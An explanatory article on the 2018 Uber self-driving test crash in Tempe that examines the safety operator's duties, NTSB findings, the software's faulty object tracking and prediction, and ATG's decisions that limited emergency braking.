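# What the operator knew about the automation's limits in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

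## What happened in Tempe, and what was the operator there to do?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), the division of the ride-hailing company Uber that built and tested self-driving vehicles. Rafaela Vasquez, an ATG employee, sat in the driver's seat. As the "vehicle operator", she had to watch the road and the car, and take over when the car could not handle a situation. People have disagreed ever since about what she knew of the system's limits.

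The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent twenty months on the case. It was the agency's first investigation of a fatal crash involving a self-driving test vehicle, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). Most of the reliable information about that night comes from the investigation.

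### The crash

The fullest account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the agency's final report. The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 SUV that ATG had modified with its own sensors, computers and software. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route that included downtown Tempe. At 9:58 p.m. it was heading north on N. Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit there, and the software had done all the driving for the previous 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit by street lamps.

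Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes from the median. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further north, at the junction with Curry Road. Signs on the median told pedestrians to use a crosswalk, although the median also had an X of red brick that looked like a footpath. The front of the car hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB found that the car had slowed from 45 mph for a right turn the software had planned at Curry Road, not in response to Herzberg. She died at the scene. Vasquez, who was 44, was unhurt.

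The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, delayed braking for one second, and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. Until about a second before the impact, Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show.

Neither woman's name appears in the NTSB's reports. The names come from press coverage, such as Fortune (2019) for Herzberg and ISHN, an industrial safety trade magazine, for Vasquez.

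### Why a self-driving car had a person in it

The NTSB distinguishes the automated driving system (ADS) in ATG's car from the driver assistance in many ordinary cars by who is doing the driving. Driver assistance may hold the lane, keep a distance from the car ahead, or brake when a collision is close, but the person remains responsible at every moment for operating the vehicle and spotting hazards. An ADS takes over the whole driving task, though sometimes only in certain places or weather. Within those limits, the system controls the car and has to avoid hazards.

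SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the industry's usual scale for driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. According to the NTSB, ATG intended its system to be Level 4, meaning the car would drive itself within a defined area without needing a person ready to take over.

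On its routes, the Volvo's automated system changed lanes, overtook slow vehicles, made turns, and stopped at traffic lights and stop signs, using a roof-mounted lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. It could do this only on roads that ATG had already mapped in detail. In Tempe, ATG also limited the system to 45 mph and ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed night driving. The software prevented anyone from switching the system on outside the mapped roads, but the operator was responsible for keeping to conditions such as the weather limits, and so had to know them.

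ATG's system was developmental, meaning it was unfinished and the company was running it on public roads to improve it. The NTSB describes this kind of development as a process in which engineers expect errors and failures and look for limitations, so someone had to catch the failures. According to NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, Uber said the system relied on "an attentive operator" to intervene if it did not perform properly during testing. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* calls the operator the "primary countermeasure" in emergencies, meaning situations that only very hard or very abrupt braking could resolve. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking might have provided another safeguard, but they switched off whenever ATG's system was driving.

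Vasquez had to supervise without a break, as a Level 2 driver does, but the car did the work of a Level 4 vehicle. A Level 2 car handles only part of the driving, which makes it fairly obvious that the driver is needed. Vasquez's car usually drove the whole loop on its own.

### The operator's duties

ATG's procedures gave the operator four things to do once the system was engaged, and the NTSB lists them.

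The operator had to monitor the road and the behaviour of the ADS, take control in an emergency to avoid a collision, and report unusual events by "tagging" them on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard. She had to keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal so that she could take control quickly. ATG told investigators that this posture was also meant to keep operators vigilant.

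The operator had to take over even in situations well short of an imminent crash. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, which covers how ATG ran its testing, gives as examples the car running a red light, encroaching on another lane, or leaving its intended route. In any such case the operator had to steer, brake or do whatever else would prevent an accident. The report also lists duties that have little to do with safety, such as filling in driving reports and acting as an "ambassador" for the technology with the public.

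Operators tagged events to give the engineers information. They could mark something of interest outside (such as a stopped school bus), a mistake by the ADS, or a fault with equipment in the car. While the car was moving, each tag took one or two taps, and operators were instructed to make it as soon as possible after the event if driving conditions were safe. The task was small, but it required looking away from the road, which was in tension with the duty to monitor. Until the autumn of 2017, ATG had a second employee in the passenger seat to do the tagging, but by the time of the crash one person did both jobs.

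### Switching the system on and off

To engage the ADS, the operator pulled up a red knob on the centre console and then pressed a silver button behind it. Any braking, steering or acceleration by the operator returned the car to manual control at once, as did pushing the red knob down or unfastening the seat belt.

The system could also disengage itself, and the NTSB distinguishes two cases. When the car was about to leave the mapped area, the operator heard an alert in advance. If she did nothing, another alert sounded as the system disengaged, and the car began to slow gently. When something broke, such as a sensor or the data recording, the alert sounded only as the system disengaged.

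Tablet data show that on the night of the crash, 19 minutes and 25 seconds before the impact, an alert told Vasquez that the ADS was disengaging. She took manual control three seconds later, tagged the event, and re-engaged the system ten seconds after taking over. It stayed on until the crash. So the alert worked, she recognised it, and she did what ATG's procedures required. The three seconds don't measure how fast she could have reacted to a person in the road, because nothing suggests that she was in danger at the time. Even so, they are much longer than the 0.2 seconds' notice she got before the impact. ATG had built in advance warning for the predictable event of reaching the edge of a map, but an obstacle in the car's path came with no such warning.

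### What there is to know about a machine

A person supervising a machine can have two kinds of knowledge about it, and people arguing about Vasquez tend to confuse them. *Design knowledge* is knowing in advance what the system will and will not do. *State knowledge* is knowing what the system has detected at a given moment and what it is about to do.

A household smoke alarm shows the difference between knowing how a device can fail and knowing whether it has failed. Most people know that an alarm with a flat battery stays silent, but someone standing under a silent alarm still cannot tell whether its battery is flat, and rereading the manual would not help. Many alarms chirp when the battery runs low, which lets the person know the current condition of that particular alarm.

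An ATG operator could likewise have known exactly how hard the software was allowed to brake, with nothing in the car to show her that it had just reached that limit. She largely did not need to be told, because she could brake for what she saw through the windscreen, and this is why ATG gave operators the duty to monitor the road. But the NTSB notes that in emergencies ATG expected the operator to step in only if a collision was truly imminent, not because the software had misjudged an object. To apply that rule, an operator has to guess whether the car is about to deal with the hazard by itself, and that guess depends on knowing both the software's limits and when it has reached one.

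*Automation complacency* is a commonly discussed failure of supervision in which a person who has seen an automated system work well many times monitors it poorly. The NTSB stresses that the more rarely a system fails, the worse people are at noticing when it does. According to the NTSB's operations document, Vasquez had driven the Tempe loop 73 times and had spent 152 hours in autonomous mode. Someone who knows that a system has limits can still become complacent and stop watching it.

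Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that the term locates the fault in the human's head, when a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine trips round the same loop. The NTSB itself says that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. The term can describe this pattern of behaviour without deciding whose fault it is.

*Mode confusion* is misjudging which mode a machine is in. ATG's car had two modes, computer control and manual control, and confusing them would have mattered a lot because the Volvo's own emergency braking worked only in manual. There is no sign that Vasquez confused them, as she had turned on computer control herself 19 minutes before the crash.

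An *automation surprise* occurs when a machine does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user did expect. For example, a person has an automation surprise if they expect a car to brake for a pedestrian and feel it continue at the same speed. Whether Vasquez could have had one depends on what she expected of the car, and therefore on what she knew about its design.

### The official record

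The NTSB published its evidence in three stages. The preliminary report came out on 24 May 2018, according to Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018). The four-page report gives no probable cause and opens with a warning that later work may correct it. Eno Center for Transportation's *Three Takeaways from NTSB’s Preliminary Report* (2018) called it the first official federal report of a crash involving an automated driving system. On 5 November 2019 the agency opened its public docket, which has more than 400 pages of factual reports and supporting documents, including those on vehicle automation and operations, but also gives no probable cause. The board adopted the final report, with findings, a probable cause and recommendations, on 19 November 2019.

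In its preliminary report of May 2018, the NTSB warned that the information could change, and some of it did. The preliminary report stated that the system "is not designed to alert the operator". According to the final report, the design did include an alert, which sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The NTSB also revised several timings and the threshold for emergency braking. Anything written about the crash in the spring or summer of 2018 is likely to repeat the early version.

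Uber's ATG was a formal party to the investigation, along with Volvo and Arizona's transportation department, and it supplied the data from its own system. Investigators compared the car's recorded movements with data from Volvo's separate control modules and found them consistent. Volvo's modules held no data on what ATG's software detected and planned, so investigators could not use them to check that part of ATG's data.

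The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does not assign fault or blame. Under federal regulations, its investigations are fact-finding and do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, and a statute bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Its "probable cause" is a judgement about how a crash happened, meant to help prevent others. In Tempe, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was visually distracted by her phone. It listed failings at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) among the contributing factors.

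The NTSB found that Vasquez was knowledgeable about the system's operation and that her knowledge was not a factor in the crash. This contradicts the popular account, in which nobody had told her that the car would not brake hard in an emergency and she trusted it to stop. Taken literally, though, the NTSB's finding is about how the system operated in general, and it leaves open what she could have known about the car's state in the last few seconds. Even if she did not know about the design, that helped cause the crash only if knowing would have changed what she did, and she was not looking at the road for most of the time that mattered.

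## What did the car detect, predict and plan in the last six seconds?

The car's sensors first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away and kept detecting her until impact. The software never forecast that she would walk across the road. For about four of the 5.6 seconds between first detection and impact, it forecast that she would stay where she was or travel up the lane beside the car.

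### From detection to a plan

While ATG's system was driving, it continually repeated the same steps. The lidar, radars and cameras detected objects around the car. The software calculated each object's heading and speed and labeled it a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, or "other" if it could not identify it. It then assigned the object a *goal*, meaning what an object of that kind typically does in that place. From the goal and the *tracking history* (the object's stored past positions), it generated several possible paths. If one of those paths crossed the car's own, the software changed the *motion plan* (the car's planned route and speed) or started a hazard response.

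The software would label a car in the next lane as a vehicle and give it the goal of driving along that lane. If the car's recent positions showed it drifting towards the line, the tracking history should shift its predicted path sideways, and the software could make room.

The software combined data from radar, lidar and cameras, giving priority to some sensors over others and to newer observations over older ones. The radars had a range of 180 metres ahead in a narrow beam, while the lidar had a range of a little over 100 metres in every direction. This probably explains why the radar detected Herzberg first, when she was about 107 metres away. The lidar first detected her 0.4 seconds later, at about 99 metres. The cameras seem to have contributed little. She becomes visible in the forward video only about two seconds before the impact, although investigators who visited the site at night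 found that a person there could see much more than the video shows.

### The timeline

The table shows the NTSB's timeline of the car's approach, built from ATG's data, up to the moment the software detected an emergency. "Static" means that the software predicted the object would not move. Each prediction applied until the next one replaced it.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Forecast |
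|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
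| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path; software recognises an emergency |

Herzberg was simply walking across the road from the car's left to its right. She had just entered the left through lane 3.9 seconds before the impact, and she was partly in the car's lane by 1.5 seconds before it. The lanes are 13.6 feet wide, so she was walking at between five and six feet per second, a brisk pace.

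1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass the object on its right. That would have worked if the object had stayed still, but Herzberg was walking to the right, into the gap the car needed. The plan remained valid for two more data points, but 0.3 seconds after generating it the software could no longer steer around her.

The software recognised an emergency because she was now directly in front of the car, though it still classified her as a bicycle and wrongly predicted that she would travel along the car's lane. ATG's braking rules determined what the car did in the remaining 1.2 seconds.

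The full timeline shows that the software dropped the bicycle label after about a second and went back to "other", when Herzberg was less than 100 feet from the car. The NTSB's preliminary report had shortened the sequence to unknown object, vehicle and then bicycle, which gives the false impression that the software was gradually working out what she was.

In the table, the car slows slightly as it approaches the pedestrian, but only for an upcoming right turn. The software had planned this slowing 3.6 seconds before the impact. An operator watching the road could have mistaken it for a response to the pedestrian and waited to see whether the car would avoid her. This is an inference, and the investigation found no sign that anyone made this mistake. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the impact. Any false reassurance would have come mostly in the last two seconds, because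 by 2.5 seconds before the impact the car had lost only 0.2 mph from its peak, too little to feel. It lost another 0.8 mph over the next second.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

The NTSB gives three reasons why the software could not predict Herzberg's path: it never identified her as a pedestrian, it ignored the tracking history of any object whose label had changed, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking. The first was a recognition error, and the other two came from ATG's design. The design also treated objects labelled "other" as static, which the NTSB describes but does not list as a reason. The system reported no sensor failures during the trip.

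Whenever an object's label changed, the software treated the object as new and stopped using its earlier positions, which left it with a single position and no way to work out direction or speed. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before the impact, the pedestrian's label changed several times, and after each change the software went back to predicting that she would stay where she was. The lidar had been detecting her throughout, so the system had received enough data to work out that she was moving sideways, but the software was designed not to use positions recorded before a label change.

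Objects labelled "other" were a separate problem. ATG assigned them no goal because the software could not predict what an unidentified object was likely to do. The software treated each object's current position as fixed and ignored the object unless that position was directly in the car's path. This assumption is harmless for a traffic cone but poor for an object that has moved several feet since the sensors last detected it.

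The system also assigned no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could classify them as pedestrians. The NTSB's final analysis states that the system could identify pedestrians but would not give them the goal of jaywalking. According to the design description in the NTSB's automation report, the software could predict a path for a person away from a crosswalk from their observed speed, as long as it kept detecting them as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* mistakenly states that the system could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. One passage in the automation report does invite that reading, since it gives the missing crosswalk as the reason the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The final analysis instead attributes that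 failure to the difficulty of object identification for any automated driving system.

The missing goal therefore had no effect by itself that night, because the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. But it meant that even a correct label would not have been enough. The label would also have had to stay the same long enough to build up a history, and hers did not. ATG had reason to expect this situation. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing between junctions.

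The timeline suggests that the goals the software assigned to vehicles and bicycles harmed the car's predictions at least as much as the loss of history did. The label sometimes held steady. It stayed at "other" for a full second, from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before the impact, and at "bicycle" for about 1.1 seconds, from 2.6 to 1.5. Herzberg walked about six feet sideways in that second period, so the software should have had a usable history, but it still forecast a bicycle riding up the left lane. The most likely explanation is that the assumption that bicycles follow lanes outweighed her recent positions. This is tentative, because the NTSB notes that path prediction drew on many factors that its table leaves out.

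### A worked example

A simplified example shows how much less warning the car can have when it loses an object's tracking history. Suppose an object is 20 feet to the left of the car's lane and moves right at 5 feet per second, a little slower than Herzberg. The car will reach the crossing point in 5.5 seconds. By then the object will have moved 27.5 feet, which puts it 7.5 feet inside the 13.6-foot-wide lane, near the middle.

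The sensors measure the object's position every half second. In both versions of the software, the label changes at every measurement. One version discards the earlier positions, while the other keeps them and extends the line through them. The last two columns give each version's forecast of where the object will be when the car arrives.

| Seconds until the car arrives | Object's actual position | Forecast, history erased | Forecast, history kept |
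|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 20 ft left of the lane | 20 ft left | 20 ft left (only one position so far) |
| 5.0 | 17.5 ft left | 17.5 ft left | 7.5 ft inside the lane |
| 4.0 | 12.5 ft left | 12.5 ft left | 7.5 ft inside |
| 3.0 | 7.5 ft left | 7.5 ft left | 7.5 ft inside |
| 2.0 | 2.5 ft left | 2.5 ft left | 7.5 ft inside |
| 1.5 | At the edge of the lane | At the edge | 7.5 ft inside |

The version that keeps the object's history predicts the collision from the second measurement, 5 seconds before impact. The version that erases it always locates the object correctly but mispredicts where it will go, so it finds no conflict until the object reaches the lane, 1.5 seconds before impact. At 45 mph, the car travels about 230 feet in the 3.5 seconds between those two points. ATG's software also first placed Herzberg partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact, which is not surprising because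 the example uses the rough geometry of N. Mill Avenue.

Giving the object the goal of travelling along its own lane would not help the version that erases history. The object would stay the same sideways distance from the car's lane, so the third column would not change.

Real measurements are also noisy, which makes a long history more valuable. Suppose each measured position is typically off by half a foot. Two measurements half a second apart then give a forecast, 5 seconds ahead, that is typically off by about 7 feet, so the object could be anywhere across the lane. With measurements 1.5 seconds apart and 4 seconds to go, the error shrinks to about 2 feet, and the forecast is good enough to act on. A system that restarts its history every half second never reaches that accuracy.

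### Unstable labels are normal

ATG's rule was harmful because labels change often. Herzberg was hard to classify because a person walking beside a bicycle is about as long as a cyclist but moves at about the speed of a pedestrian.

*Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) reports a test in which a lidar classifier correctly labelled 47 of 48 road users for most of the time it tracked them. The exception was a cyclist riding straight at the sensor, whose narrow outline resembled a pedestrian's. Even when the classifier was right for most of a track, the label could pass through several classes while the software's estimate of the object's size was still growing. The paper suggests having the software remember past classifications and favour the class that has been most probable over the whole track.

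*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses the Tempe crash to argue that developers should write down testable requirements for perception. One example rule is that the software must classify a new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. The paper shows an image classifier breaking this rule in less than a tenth of a second on consecutive images from KITTI, a public dataset of driving scenes. The classifier labelled one road user a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third. ATG's software had broken the rule by 4.2 seconds before the impact, when its label for the pedestrian changed from "other" to "vehicle".

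A test like this would have exposed the problem before the crash if ATG had run it on recordings of people crossing with bicycles. It is less clear whether the test should require a stable label. Hekmatnejad and colleagues say the rule may be too strict and suggest requiring the right class in, say, four frames out of five. That standard is reasonable for a classifier, but it would have been useless for ATG's system, in which a single wrong frame was enough to erase the object's history. They attribute the failure to predict Herzberg's path to the lack of one consistent class, but the inconsistency did so much harm only because ATG had made the prediction depend on the class staying the same.

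### What ATG changed

ATG changed its prediction software before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. According to the NTSB, the new software kept an object's previous positions when its label changed, and used all of them, along with the object's possible goals, to generate paths. It could now also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The NTSB lists no separate change for objects labelled "other", though the software could presumably work out their direction from the retained positions too.

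A tracker can keep an object's history fairly easily when the sensors never lose sight of it, as in Tempe, but this is much harder when they do. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) tested seven pedestrian trackers on data that a mobile robot had recorded around a university campus, and examined what happened when the detector lost a person. After one second without a detection, the best tracker still reported the right person in the right place in 45 per cent of cases. The second best did so in 37 per cent, and the other five in less than 1 per cent. Several did better at recognising people once they were detected again. One gave a valid position throughout a half-second gap in only about 0.2 per cent of cases, but recognised the returning person as the same one in 79 per cent. That is useful for rebuilding a history, but it leaves the robot's planner without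 a position to steer by during the gap.

Most path predictors still assume that the tracker has correctly followed each object over time, according to *HiMAP* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method does not need tracking identities. It stores past detections as a series of maps showing what was where at each moment, then works backwards through them from an object's current position to reconstruct its path. On Argoverse 2, a public dataset for motion forecasting, this cut the error in the predicted final position by 11 per cent compared with a strong conventional predictor, when neither had tracking identities. In principle, such a method would also cope with a label that keeps changing, because it does not need to recognise the object as the same one from frame to frame.

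When the NTSB asked how ATG's changes would have affected the crash, ATG ran the sensor data from that night through a September 2018 version of its software. ATG reported that this version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was about 88 metres (290 feet) away. The software also predicted that she would cross into the car's path and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash.

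ATG ran this simulation on its own software, and the result entered the public record as the company's own statement. Its engineers had also had six months to study the crash. The September version included other changes besides those to path prediction, so the result doesn't establish which of them made the difference. For instance, the correct classification at 4.5 seconds suggests better recognition as well as better prediction. The result is still believable because, in the worked example, retaining past positions is enough to get a warning roughly as early.

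Four seconds before the impact, the car had about 78 metres left and could have stopped short of Herzberg by braking at roughly 2.5 m/s², about a third of the 7 m/s² that ATG allowed its software to use. By the time the software identified the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, about 22 metres remained, and stopping would have taken more than 8 m/s². These figures assume steady braking, for which the deceleration needed is the square of the speed divided by twice the distance available.

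## Which braking functions were withheld, and why?

When ATG's software detected the emergency, the car still had barely enough room to stop. Tempe police calculated that the SUV could brake on that stretch of road at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². If it had braked that hard immediately and steadily, it would have stopped about a metre and a half short of Herzberg. Instead, it slowed by about 4 mph and hit her at 39 mph.

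ATG made three design decisions that limited emergency braking. It switched off Volvo's forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) whenever its own system was driving. Its software held back planned braking for one second after recognising an emergency, a period ATG called *action suppression*. After that second, the software would not brake hard if hard braking could only soften a collision and not prevent it. Early press coverage reduced these decisions to a single phrase. MIT Technology Review's *Uber’s autonomous vehicle saw pedestrian six seconds before fatal accident*, for example, reported that Uber "had disabled its vehicle's emergency braking system". ATG had different reasons for the three decisions, and some were better than others.

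### Volvo's warning and braking

The 2017 XC90 came with City Safety, a Volvo package that warns the driver of an imminent collision (FCW) and brakes by itself if the driver does nothing (AEB). The version in the Tempe car could also detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals.

Volvo gave ATG access to these functions so that they would switch off automatically when an operator engaged the ADS. Seat belt tensioners and airbags kept working whether or not the ADS was engaged.

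ATG and Volvo gave the NTSB the same two reasons for thinking that City Safety and ATG's software could not run together. ATG's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. Volvo had also not designed the car's brake module to rank commands from two automatic systems, so the module would have had no rule for choosing if City Safety had commanded full braking while ATG's software commanded gentle braking.

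Both reasons concern integrating City Safety with ATG's own system, and neither implies that City Safety was bad at avoiding pedestrians. ATG had solved both problems by the time it resumed road testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash. It had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority in which circumstances. The NTSB's reports don't record how much work this took, or whether ATG had considered doing it before it put the cars on public roads.

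According to the NTSB, ATG's software did not provide the equivalent protection that could have made the shutdown reasonable, and in some respects it was worse at avoiding collisions than the system it replaced. The agency concluded that switching off FCW and AEB "without replacing their full capabilities" removed a layer of protection and raised the risk of testing on public roads.

### How Volvo's system might have performed

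Volvo simulated the crash with City Safety switched on. It ran 20 variations of Herzberg's movement based on video from the car's forward-facing cameras, changing her walking speed and crossing angle. The simulated system recognised that she was on a collision course at 50 metres, when she was fully within the radar's range and the camera's view. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before impact.

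With no reaction from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk out of its path, so it could miss her without stopping completely.

Volvo's City Safety would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before ATG's software recognised the emergency, a difference of about four metres at that speed. Its advantage in the simulation therefore came mostly from braking as soon as it judged the collision imminent, and only in small part from recognising the danger earlier.

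There are good reasons to treat the simulation's result with caution. It assumed ideal sensors, although ATG's software had had difficulty recognising Herzberg. It also assumed that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and Volvo was testing its own product. The result is also hard to reconcile with City Safety's published limits. The pedestrian function worked at speeds up to 43 mph, but the test car was doing 44.6 mph when the warning would have sounded and about 43.6 mph when braking would have begun. According to the NTSB, City Safety could cut the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, or 30 mph for a cyclist. A car braking from 43 mph would therefore still be doing at least 13 mph, which is more than the simulation's worst result. The NTSB does not comment on the mismatch.

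Tests with real cars reduce some of these doubts. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Thatcham ran the test in the dark, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2018), a US research group backed by insurers. This is the most relevant evidence because the test used real sensors at about the speed of the crash.

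Other tests were less demanding. Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, had not tested the XC90 since it began rating pedestrian braking, so the NTSB relied on its test of a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology. That car avoided an adult crossing the road at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph). IIHS cites a similar Euro NCAP result for the smaller XC60, and the XC90 was very good at avoiding a pedestrian in IIHS's own track tests at 35 mph. Neither organisation's results cover a car travelling at 44 mph, and braking distance rises with the square of speed.

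David Zuby, then the chief research officer at IIHS, said in its August 2018 report that Volvo's system "would have prevented or mitigated this crash". He was less certain that Herzberg would have lived, telling Claims Journal (2018) only that it was "possible". The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. That seems about right, since the evidence suggests that the car would likely have hit her at a much lower speed and could plausibly have missed her.

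### The rule in ATG's software

With Volvo's functions off, the car had only ATG's braking rules. These let the software brake at up to 7 m/s² (0.71 g), about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road. A limit on jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, weakened the braking more. At the maximum of 5 m/s³, the software needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s².

From 45 mph, a car braking steadily at the 7 m/s² limit stops in about 29 metres. If the braking has to build up at the 5 m/s³ limit, the car needs about 42 metres, which it covers in a little over two seconds at 45 mph. ATG defined an emergency as any situation in which avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, so a stationary obstacle in the lane would count as one if the software recognised it less than about two seconds ahead.

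As the NTSB describes it, the software worked through the following steps:

1. Work out whether the car can avoid the hazard with deceleration of no more than 7 m/s² and jerk of no more than 5 m/s³. If it can, change the planned speed or route and carry on.
2. If it can't, treat the situation as an emergency. Suppress planned braking for one second, without alerting the operator. Use the second to verify the hazard and look for another path, unless the operator takes control.
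3. After one second, check again. If the hazard has gone, continue driving.
4. If the hazard remains but braking within both limits would now avoid it, brake up to those limits.
5. If braking within the limits would not avoid it, sound an alert and begin to slow down gradually. Do not use maximum braking just to reduce the speed of impact.

Step 4, which appears to permit emergency braking, could rarely have applied to a real obstacle that stayed in the way. An emergency already required more braking than the limits allowed, and after another second of driving towards the same obstacle, the car would be closer and need to brake harder still. Step 4 could apply only if something had changed, such as a vehicle ahead speeding up again or the software correcting its estimate of an object's position. This follows from the NTSB's description of the logic, though the agency doesn't make the point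 itself.

The phrase "emergency braking was disabled" was nearly right about the effect of ATG's rule when a hazard persisted, but wrong about the mechanism. The car could brake hard for a hazard, but only if it recognised the hazard early enough.

The rule also limited how much a slightly better forecast would have helped. If the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly two seconds before impact, instead of predicting it wrongly until 1.2 seconds before, the car would have had about 38 metres left and needed about 42 to stop within both limits. The software would still have classified the situation as an emergency, held back its braking for a second, and then determined that the collision was unavoidable.

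### From 1.2 seconds to the impact

The table continues the timeline from the point at which the software recognised the emergency.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The plan to steer around Herzberg no longer works. The software recognises an emergency and action suppression begins. No alert sounds. |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends. Avoiding her still requires more than the limits allow. An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown. |
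| 0.02 | 39.0 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel to the left, which disengages the ADS. |
| 0 | 39 | The car hits Herzberg. |
| 0.7 after | 37 | Vasquez brakes. |

When suppression began, the braking needed to stop in time was slightly above ATG's limit. When it ended, about 3.5 metres remained, and the delay had raised the braking needed to roughly 46 m/s², five times what the car could physically achieve. By then, the software's calculation that it could not avoid the collision was correct.

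The one-second wait also determined when the alert sounded. If the software had recognised the emergency a quarter of a second later, the car would have hit her during the wait, before any alert sounded.

It isn't clear whether the gradual slowdown ever started. The car's speed fell by 1.5 mph between the alert and the steering input, much faster than in the preceding second, so some braking may have begun. But the NTSB found that a slight communication delay left the data unclear. Turning the wheel put the car into manual mode, in which Volvo's functions normally worked, but by then the car was only about 35 centimetres from the point of impact.

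### Two accounts of the alert

The NTSB's preliminary report described a system designed without an alert for the operator, but its final report records one, and the NTSB did not explain the difference. The preliminary account spread widely before the final report corrected it, and both MIT Technology Review and IIHS repeated that the system gave the operator no warning.

The two versions conflict less than they appear to. According to the NTSB's automation report, the sound indicated that the controlled slowdown was starting. It played only when the software was no longer trying to avoid the collision, and nothing sounded when the software recognised the emergency. The preliminary report may have been referring to that earlier moment, and for that moment it was right. It was wrong about the system as a whole, and the final report supersedes it.

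Some later accounts say the operator was warned earlier than she was. IEEE Spectrum reported that the software suppressed braking for a full second "while simultaneously alerting" the operator and handing back control. The alert came at the end of that second, and the automated driving system stayed engaged until Vasquez turned the wheel. Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), written from the same documents, correctly puts the alarm 0.2 seconds before impact.

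Vasquez raised her eyes to the road about one second before the impact, about 0.8 seconds before the alert sounded. The alert therefore did not prompt her to look up, and it could have given her almost no information that she could not already see. If it had sounded 1.2 seconds before the impact, a reader would naturally assume that she looked up because of it and then failed to act on the warning.

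### What braking could still have achieved

Basic mechanics and the NTSB's recorded speeds give a rough estimate of each limit's effect, though the calculations here are not the NTSB's. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) when the emergency began. The recorded speeds imply that it covered about 18.7 metres in the next second and 3.6 metres in the last 0.2 seconds, so it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact at the start.

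If the car had braked steadily at 7 m/s² from 19.3 m/s over 22.3 m, it would have reached Herzberg at about 7.8 m/s, or 17 mph. The square of the final speed equals the square of the initial speed minus twice the deceleration times the distance, and 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3 is about 60.

That assumes full braking from the first instant, which ATG's jerk limit ruled out. With deceleration growing by 5 m/s² every second, the car loses 2.5*t*² m/s of speed in *t* seconds and travels 19.3*t* − (5/6)*t*³ metres. It covers the 22.3 metres in about 1.23 seconds, before deceleration reaches 7 m/s², and hits at 35 mph, having lost only 3.8 m/s. With ATG's later limit of 20 m/s³, deceleration reaches 7 m/s² after 0.35 seconds and the car hits at 23 mph.

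| Braking | Estimated speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 39 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once, but only from 0.2 seconds before impact | 37 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds, jerk limit 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
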